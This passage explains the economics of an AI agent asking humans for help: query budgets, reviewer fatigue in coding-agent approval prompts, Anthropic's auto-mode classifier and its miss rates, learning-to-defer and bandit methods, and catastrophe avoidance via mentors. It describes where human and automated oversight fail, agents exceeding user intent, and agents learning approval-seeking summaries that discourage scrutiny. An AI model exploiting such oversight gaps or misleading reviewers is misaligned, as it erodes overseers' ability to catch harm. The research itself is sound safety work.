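The right μ makes the agent use exactly B queries, choosing among ties if necessary. If the agent would use fewer than B even with μ at zero, the limit makes no difference and μ is zero. No other set of B queries can do better, because it would swap a query with a net value of at least μ for one with a net value of at most μ. This μ is the shadow price, the value of one more query when the limit is binding. The limits on abstention discussed earlier lead to a threshold for the same reason.

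Suppose an agent has ten queries for a hundred decisions, and each query costs 3 dollars of someone's time:

| Value of the answer | Number of decisions | Net value of each query |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 4 | $57 |
| $25 | 10 | $22 |
| $9 | 26 | $6 |
| $2 | 60 | −$1 |

Without a limit, the agent would ask about the first 40 decisions in the table. With ten queries, it should ask about all four 60-dollar decisions and six of the 25-dollar ones. An eleventh query would add 22 dollars, so the shadow price is 22 dollars. The total depends heavily on how the agent chooses:

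| Rule | Queries | Total net value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at every tenth decision | 10 | $54 |
| Ask whenever VoI is above $3, until the queries run out | 10 | $151 |
| Ask where the answers are worth most | 10 | $360 |
| Ask whenever VoI is above $3, with no limit | 40 | $604 |

The first two totals are averages over all the orders in which the decisions could arrive. Asking whenever VoI exceeds c is the right rule when queries are unlimited, but under a budget, an agent that follows it wastes most of its queries on answers worth 9 dollars.

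The shadow price also shows whether the limit is sensible. In this example, the person should allow an eleventh question unless it would cause more than 22 dollars of trouble beyond the usual 3 dollars. If a second agent has a shadow price of 6 dollars, letting this agent ask one more question and the second agent one fewer gains 16 dollars without extra interruptions.

### Saving queries for later decisions

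The agent can pick the ten best queries only if it knows what decisions are coming, though it doesn't need to know their order. If it knows there will be exactly four 60-dollar decisions and ten 25-dollar ones, it can reserve four queries for the 60-dollar decisions and use the other six on 25-dollar decisions as they arrive, which gives it the full 360 dollars.

More often, the agent knows only how likely each kind of decision is. Let F(n, k) be the most it can expect to gain from n more decisions with k queries left. If it asks now, it faces the remaining n − 1 decisions with one query fewer. It should therefore ask when:

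VoI − c > F(n − 1, k) − F(n − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the current shadow price, which changes after every decision. Suppose the agent has one query left, and the net value of asking at each decision is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 dollars. The agent should ask only if the net value of asking now is more than 17 dollars when nine decisions remain after the current one, 14.80 dollars when four remain, and 10 dollars when one remains. At the last decision, any positive net value is enough, since an unused query is worth nothing.

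An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can adjust μ, its price for a query, as it goes. With a budget of one query per ten decisions, it might raise μ by 4.50 dollars after each query and lower it by 50 cents after each decision it makes alone, without letting μ fall below zero. The increases and decreases cancel out when the agent asks about one decision in ten. If it asks more often than that, μ rises and the agent becomes more selective.

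This method assumes that valuable questions arrive fairly evenly. An accounting agent that faces its hardest decisions on the last day of the month would use up its queries on minor matters in quiet weeks, so it should keep some in reserve. A strict limit may also leave the agent with no query when an answer is worth thousands of dollars. A designer can avoid this by penalizing extra queries heavily instead of forbidding them.

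### When each question costs a different amount

One objection to all these examples is that they use a simple penalty for each question, although the burden of a question depends on when it is asked and how many came before it.

The decision rule allows the cost of a question to vary. In Dong and colleagues' general form, the agent subtracts a cost that can be any function of its whole conversation with the user. The cost of the next question is the amount it adds to that total. The constant penalty in their experiments is a special case.

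When each question costs more than the last, an agent can lose money by considering one question at a time. Suppose its first question of the day costs 1 dollar, its second 2 dollars and its third 4 dollars. It can now ask for an answer worth 1.50 dollars, and it expects two later opportunities to ask for answers worth 3 dollars each. If it asks now, it gains 50 cents, and the next question gains 1 dollar. The third would lose 1 dollar, so the agent skips it and earns 1.50 dollars in total. If it skips the first opportunity instead, the two later questions gain 2 dollars and 1 dollar, for a total of 3 dollars. The agent therefore has to count the increase in the cost of later questions as part of the cost of asking now. Repeated questions may also make the human less accurate, which changes q as well as c.

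Finding the right cost function is the harder problem. Participants in the email experiment reported about 2.5 points more stress on a 20-point scale, but the experiment provides no way to convert those points into dollars. Asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption gives a dollar figure, though it may vary greatly between people.

A designer can at least check how precise the estimate of c needs to be. In the example of a hundred decisions, an agent without a budget would ask about the same 40 decisions at any query cost between 2 and 9 dollars. A mistaken estimate changes what the agent does only when an answer's value lies between the estimated cost and the true one, and the loss on each such decision is at most the error in the estimate.

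## Reviewers who become less reliable the more they are asked

The rule for deferring to a fallible human, (p − q)L > c, treats the human error probability q as fixed for each kind of case. But someone who has just approved sixty harmless commands may hardly read the next one. If each query raises q for later queries, the value of asking depends partly on how often the agent asks.

Much of the evidence comes from approval prompts, in which a coding agent shows a person a proposed command and waits for a yes or no before running it.

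### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost everything it proposes. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026) and 97% in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

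Anthropic therefore tested people with a command they should have refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

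The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same.

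Fatigue can explain only part of this failure, because even early in a session the testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. Another possible reason is that prompts show commands rather than their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and lists the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

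### What a test environment can show

The experiment is good evidence that professionals often approve a clearly dangerous command when it arrives in a stream of ordinary ones, but weaker evidence about how often they do so at work. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than the owner of a live database would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Because no command ran, the study counted approvals rather than damage, and some of the approved commands might have failed or done reversible harm.

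Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach fifty prompts, part of the fall reflects who they were rather than how tired they had become. The results also don't include how many safe commands each side would have blocked, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

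Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It counted harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could account for some of the difference.

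People seem to look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex, although a plan may also contain more to disagree with.

People who check an agent's code may not check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who knew of none.

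Even a reviewer who reads carefully may not give the agent an independent opinion. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that a person's agreement with an agent's plan can be weak evidence that the plan is right, although the study did not test accuracy, since neither option was wrong.

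### What an approval step is worth

Let h be the probability that a proposed action would do harm, and let the catch rate r be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks. If the agent acts without a prompt, the expected loss is hL. With a prompt, harm occurs only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss is (1 − r)hL + c. The difference is:

Value of an approval step = r × h × L − c

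This is the deferral rule with p = h and q = (1 − r)h. The step is worthwhile when L > c/(rh).

Suppose that reading a prompt takes six seconds of a person's time at 60 dollars an hour, so c is 10 cents, and that one action in a thousand is harmful:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Stakes needed to justify a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $100 |
| As good as auto mode in the test | 89% | $112 |
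| Testers early in a session | 17% | $588 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $735 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2,000 |

The stakes needed to justify a prompt are about 6.5 times as high at a catch rate of 13.6% as at 89%. This ratio is 89/13.6, so it holds for any values of c and h.

The formula assumes that the reviewer never blocks a safe action. If the reviewer blocks a share f of safe actions and each mistake costs d, the value falls by (1 − h)fd. Blocking 1% of safe actions at 5 dollars each would cost about 5 cents per prompt, about 1.5 times the cost of the reviewer's time.

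The correction must be larger if each prompt also lowers the catch rate for later ones. Suppose the rate starts at 17% and falls by 0.2 percentage points with every prompt, reaching 5% at the sixty-first prompt. A session contains 60 routine commands, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, followed by one command with a 1-in-20 chance. Harm costs 1,000 dollars and a prompt costs 4 cents.

Considered alone, every routine prompt is worthwhile, since even the sixtieth is worth 5.2 cents before its cost. But each one also lowers the chance of catching harm from the last command by 0.2 points, which is worth 10 cents. Its full cost is therefore 14 cents:

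| Routine commands with a prompt | Total value, including the prompt for the last command |
|---|---|
| 0 | $8.46 |
| 15 | $8.70 |
| 60 | $6.72 |

The best policy is to ask about the riskiest command and a few others. Asking about everything is worse than asking only about the riskiest command, even without a help budget, because the prompts use up the reviewer's attention.

### An automated check as a third option

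Besides acting alone or asking a person, an agent can submit the action to an automated check, whose catch rate does not fall as the session goes on.

Auto mode's check has two stages. A fast filter first examines the action and errs on the side of blocking it. If the filter flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

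Anthropic reported in March that the full check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

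A person could also review every action, but the experiment suggests this would add little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If a prompt costs 10 cents and the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, these extra catches would justify a second review only when more than about 17,500 dollars is at stake.

The check could also decide which commands the person sees. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are harmful, and the check blocks 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. It would block about 49 commands, 9 of them harmful. If the person reviewed only the blocked commands, they would read about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 18% of those prompts would be for harmful commands instead of 0.1%. The person would have much more reason to read each prompt, but about one harmful command would get through without a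 human seeing it.

In practice, auto mode asks the person even less often than this. The agent first looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user directly. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

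That default makes sense for users who approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic described the change as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the formula, the choice for a careful reviewer depends on that person's own catch rate, which may be far above the testers' average.

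### Counting a person's workload as part of the problem

An agent that still relies on a person has to decide which tasks to give them while they are most alert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) proposes FALCON, a method for dividing a series of classification tasks between a machine and a human who gets tired.

Their simulated human improves during a short warm-up and then declines. Let n be the number of cases the human has already answered in the session. Accuracy starts at w₀ and rises to a peak of w₁ after n₁ cases:

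Accuracy = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)(n/n₁)²

After that, it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum of w₂:

Accuracy = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + exp(s(n − n₂)))

Here n₂ is the number of cases at which half the decline has happened, and s sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's sets of example values and a session of 200 cases, the human is wrong 10% of the time at the start, almost never after 10 answers, 15% of the time after 75, and 28% after 100. If queries were free, a machine that is wrong 20% of the time would gain from deferring only until the human had answered about 82 cases.

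But comparing p with the current q can use up the human's most reliable answers on cases where deferring helps only slightly. FALCON therefore treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one and some total must stay within limits. The situation, or state, consists of the current case and n. Deferring raises n by one, and letting the machine answer leaves it unchanged. The system earns one point for each correct answer and learns by trial and error which cases to defer.

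The limits apply to how many cases the human answers. For example, a designer who wants the machine to handle about 40% of cases requires the human to answer between 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty for deferring grows whenever the system defers too often, and a reward for deferring grows whenever it defers too rarely. The penalty works like the shadow price of a query under a help budget.

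Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that treat the human as unchanging. They measured accuracy across the whole range of ask rates, from none to all. These are the results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, when each method had trained on the same pattern of fatigue that it faced in the test:

| Simulated human | Best other method | FALCON | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
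| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 | 3.8 |
| Tires quickly | 67.4 | 72.4 | 5.0 |

The gain grows with fatigue, as expected if it comes from managing the human's workload. Across four sets of images and a wider mix of fatigue patterns, FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

All the humans in these tests were simulated. Every case tired them equally, and they recovered only between sessions. In one test, the researchers kept the simulated answers but replaced their own fatigue curve with one from a study of people reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still performed best.

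A designer may not know in advance how a reviewer's accuracy will change over a session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) train a system to track the reviewer's accuracy using how far into the session they are and whether their recent answers were right. They tested it by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

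In a simulated version of the test, most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback on the human's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the human departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired person, it cannot detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

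In their model, the human's accuracy depends on the time in the session, not on how many cases the system has deferred. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can track a changing q, while FALCON also accounts for the system's own effect on q.

### Why asking about everything can let more harm through

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies the same idea to approval prompts. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the system sent actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer.

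This reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the system had allowed them or the reviewer had missed them:

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
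|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With reviewer fatigue included, the system was safest when it escalated between 64% and 72% of decisions. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted only the losses from the system's wrong decisions, the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate almost everything.

This shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, so the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers behave this way. With C at 50, for instance, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions reaches the 20% minimum at the 90th review and misses most of the dangerous actions after that.

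The result also depends on the risk scores. Escalating less helps because the actions with the lowest scores are more often safe, and leaving them out of the review lets the reviewer reach the dangerous ones sooner. Leaving out actions at random would let more harm through, because even the most tired reviewer in the simulation catches 20% of dangerous actions.

The percentages are of little use to a designer because they are based on a small set of difficult actions and one person's labels. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also very generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

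### Do real reviewers follow a fatigue curve?

The strongest evidence against a general fatigue curve comes from breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not change as they read 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

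The experts also became faster and raised fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The same pattern appeared in a part of the trial where two experts read each batch in opposite orders, so easier cases late in a session don't explain it.

These experts worked at their own pace, chose their own breaks and knew that a mistake could be fatal. A developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of another task has neither of the first two advantages and usually has less reason to be careful. So the study shows only that a designer shouldn't assume a decline without measuring it, not that approval prompts are harmless.

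The number of queries may also matter less than their quality. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as to give a vaccine, that a records system had shown to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw had no clear effect, and responses to new reminders did not decline over the following months.

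These are associations, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes right. But if they reflect cause and effect, FALCON's single count of past cases omits something important, because an agent that asks for the same permission ten times may reduce a reviewer's attention more than one that asks ten different questions over a day.

### Skills that decline over months

FALCON's simulated human starts every session fresh, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that some of the damage lasts beyond a session, because people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails.

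If so, asking less often is only a partial remedy. It reduces fatigue, but a developer who no longer writes code may still lose the ability to recognise a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, as well as take breaks and rotate between tasks.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while it acts. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do it. Their evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, so it gives no figure for how quickly a reviewer's catch rate might fall.

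They also describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. If developers train an agent to win approval, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that asks less often because people have always said yes could be relying on approvals nobody thought about.

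A designer can measure a reviewer's reliability more directly by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. The share caught is an estimate of r in the approval formula. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a plausible range of about 39% to 78%. Planted errors also take up the reviewer's attention, so a designer can't use many. The results can also become a record of each worker's mistakes, which an employer could use in performance reviews.

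## Asking while learning: bandit models and help from a mentor

Fatigue is a reason to ask a reviewer less often, but many answers also help with later decisions, a benefit the models described so far leave out. For example, an agent that has learned how a company files one supplier's bills doesn't need to ask again next month. A question can therefore be worth asking even when its benefit to the current decision alone wouldn't justify it.

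### One answer for many decisions

Suppose a company starts receiving bills from a new supplier, and an agent has to charge them to one of two budgets. The agent's best guess has a p = 30% chance of being wrong, and the office manager's answer has a q = 10% chance. Correcting a misfiled bill costs L = 20 dollars, and asking the manager costs 15 dollars. For a single bill, asking reduces the expected correction cost by (p − q)L = 4 dollars, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should rely on its guess.

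If the same budget is right for N bills, the answer saves 4 dollars on each of them, and the agent should ask when:

N(p − q)L > c

Here N has to be at least 4. If the supplier sends 12 bills, the net gain depends on when the agent asks:

| When the agent asks | Bills the answer covers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| First bill | 12 | $33 |
| Fourth bill | 9 | $21 |
| Ninth bill | 4 | $1 |
| Tenth bill | 3 | −$3 |

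The agent should ask about the first bill or not at all, because a later query would cost the same and its answer would apply to fewer bills. An agent in a new job, where most suppliers are new to it, should therefore ask a lot in the first month and much less afterwards.

If the agent doesn't know N, it can use the expected number of bills. When each bill has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the expected number is five, and the question is worth asking. When the chance is 70%, the expected number is 3.3, which is too few to justify asking.

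The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the agent's mistakes. If the accounts department sent back the first misfiled bill, a wrong guess would do damage only once, and the answer would again be worth only 4 dollars. The agent would also repeat any mistake in the manager's answer. There is a 10% chance that the manager's answer is wrong and causes 12 mistakes, which would cost 240 dollars, so a completely reliable second opinion would be worth up to 24 dollars.

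### Paying to see how a choice turned out

One reply settles the question about the bills, but a reply is often only weak evidence. Suppose an agent writes a daily summary in one of several formats, and the manager's reaction to each format varies from day to day. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. A learner chooses repeatedly among K options, each with an unknown average reward, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the difference between the total reward it would have received by always choosing the best option and the total it did receive.

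In the standard bandit problem, the agent sees the reward of each action without asking. An agent whose reward is a person's opinion has to ask for it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees a reward only if it asks, with each request adding a query cost c to its regret. Over T decisions, the worst-case regret of the best methods then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T in the standard problem. For a million decisions, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

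The difference comes from options that are nearly equally good. If two options differ by Δ in average reward, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² ratings, which is about 100 for Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 for Δ = 0.01. In the standard problem, each trial of the worse option adds only Δ to the regret, so learning which is better adds about 1/Δ in total. Never learning adds up to TΔ. These two amounts are equal when Δ = 1/√T, and the regret is then about √T.

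When each rating costs c, learning costs about c/Δ², because a rating is just as expensive when little depends on it. This equals TΔ when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which gives:

Regret ≈ c^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Number of queries ≈ (T/c)^(2/3)

These formulas leave out constant factors, but they show how queries and regret scale. If the penalty for each query is eight times as large, the learner should make a quarter as many queries, and its regret doubles. If the number of decisions grows a thousandfold, the number of queries grows only a hundredfold, so the ask rate falls by a factor of ten.

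Seldin and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, analyse a harder version in which the rewards can change from round to round in any way at all. In return, the learner may pay to see the rewards of as many options as it likes, including ones it did not choose. Their algorithm's regret is at most of the order of:

(cK ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T ln K)

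The second term is what remains when observations are free. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factors.

An agent usually faces different kinds of case, such as summaries for the sales team and for the lawyers. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) shows that with d unrelated kinds of case, the main term of the regret becomes (cKd)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The price has the same effect as before. Having eight times as many kinds of case doubles the regret, because the agent learns nothing about one kind from an answer about another.

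### When to stop asking

Krueger and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to query for some time and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later, because the agent will know no more at the next decision and will have fewer decisions left to improve. The twelve bills example follows the same pattern, but with a single query instead of several in a row.

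Knowing when to stop asking is difficult because the value of the next answer alone can be misleading. Suppose the manager has liked format A six times out of ten and format B four times out of ten. Whatever the next rating is, A will still look better, so one more rating has no value. But ten more could show that B is better, and they could easily be worth asking for if the agent will write hundreds of summaries. An agent that estimates the value of one question at a time, like the one Dong and colleagues built, would stop too early here.

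Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change which option looks best. Their agent asks as long as the total cost of those queries is below the regret it expects from committing to the current best option, multiplied by a constant that the designer sets. If the constant is 1 and changing the best option would take ten ratings at 2 dollars each, the agent asks only if it expects to lose more than 20 dollars by committing now. In simulations with 10,000 decisions, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

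The agent should also avoid asking about actions it has to take anyway. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compare two simple tasks. In one, all routes share the same first steps before the path forks, so the agent should ask for feedback only at the fork. In the other, the path forks at the start, so the agent should ask about every later step because its reward affects which branch is better.

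All these models assume that someone is ready to rate each action as soon as the agent takes it. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person on call is expensive. The results also favour asking many questions at the start, when the reviewer is likely to be tiring and the query cost c rising. A learner that took the findings on fatigue into account would probably spread its early questions out more and make more mistakes in the meantime.

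### A learner that must be right or ask

The bandit learner may make any number of mistakes if its total regret stays low. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a set level while outputting "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

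When there are finitely many possible rules and the mentor's answers contain no errors, the learner can learn by keeping a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far. If every rule on the list gives the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer. If the answers differ, the learner asks the mentor, and the reply eliminates at least one rule. With H possible rules, the learner asks at most H − 1 times.

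Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with several regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups that could be at the bar, but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict every fight after saying "I don't know" at most 89 times.

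An agent that must never make a mistake may still need a huge number of queries. Suppose a company has a million files and exactly one must not be deleted. The agent has to ask about each new file until it finds the important one, which can take 999,999 queries. An agent that is allowed one mistake needs no queries, because it can treat every file as deletable until it turns out to be wrong.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, prove a general version of this tradeoff for learners that find out the right answer after every prediction. A learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) · H^(1/(k+1)) queries. For a million possible rules, this gives:

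| Mistakes allowed | Queries needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

A slightly better method reduces the 2,000 to about 1,400. If 20 mistakes are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining rules, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Allowing one or two mistakes is sensible if a mistake is no worse than a few hundred queries, but in the file example, the one mistake destroys the only file that matters.

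### Why ordinary regret bounds fail for irreversible mistakes

If each reward is between 0 and 1, a regret of √T over T = 10,000 decisions is a total loss of 100, or 1% of the maximum possible reward. That is a good result for choosing the format of a summary, but it would be terrible if each unit lost were a company's only copy of its accounts.

The standard bounds assume that one decision can lose only a limited amount and that the learner can carry on afterwards as if nothing had happened, so it can try every action without lasting harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without these assumptions, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The learner can find out only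 by trying one, and it can't undo the choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

Some definitions of regret hide the problem because they compare the learner with the best policy starting from its current state. A learner in Hell then incurs no further regret, since every action there is equally bad.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

An agent that can get outside help does not need to try the dangerous action. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees an input at each step and either picks an action itself or asks a human mentor, who shows what they would do in that case, and copies them.

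Let v(x, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, provided no catastrophe has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances. If m(x) is the mentor's action, the regret is:

Regret = Π v(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π v(xₜ, aₜ)

A small risk at each step lowers a product much more than an average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance, it has to be 99.999% safe at every step. The aim is therefore for total regret, not just average regret per step, to approach zero as T grows. In real life one sees whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so the agent never observes v and learns only from the mentor.

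It also needs some way to apply an answer to other cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does on one input is nearly as safe on a similar one:

|v(x, m(x)) − v(x, m(x′))| ≤ G × distance between x and x′

Here G is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. (The paper calls it L.)

**Impossibility in general.** Even with this assumption, if the rate at which an agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others.

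Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and G equal to 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong step carries about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided one. An agent with 10,000 queries could ask once in every section and be safe, but for any ask rate that falls towards zero as T grows, some worlds have enough sections to make the agent fail.

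The mentor in that proof follows a rule that grows more complex without limit as the number of sections rises. Real mentors may be more predictable. Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the ask rate can approach zero if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that a learner could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes.

Either of two conditions is enough. The first is a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that an adversary choosing the inputs could force only a limited number of mistakes. The second has two parts: the class has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible way, and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. A storage administrator who deletes every folder untouched for longer than some fixed period meets the second condition if the folders' ages are reasonably spread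 out.

The algorithm has three parts:

1. On a small random share of the inputs, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate rule that would have chosen a different action.
2. For each input, it picks a candidate rule, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that this rule proposes.
3. If it has seen the mentor take that same action on a sufficiently similar input, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks.

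Learning the rule limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The check uses only earlier queries where the mentor chose the proposed action. For example, if a folder closely resembles twenty that the administrator kept, that is no evidence that deleting it is safe.

When the agent expects a longer job, it requires a closer match before acting alone, because small risks have more time to add up. It makes more queries in total, but they are a smaller share of its decisions.

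Together, the two results mean that danger alone does not require an agent to keep asking forever. The need to keep asking depends on whether the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn, and whether answers carry over to similar cases.

### Earning rewards as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could be useless. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards when their actions have lasting effects. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same situation and each follows its own path. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven therefore has very large regret.

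The proof shows that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophes in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If its total additional risk is at most R, it earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor over T steps. For example, if R is 1%, T is 1,000 and rewards are at most 1 per step, the difference is at most about 10. Roughly, the agent loses a lot only if it leaves the mentor's path, and the algorithm makes that unlikely.

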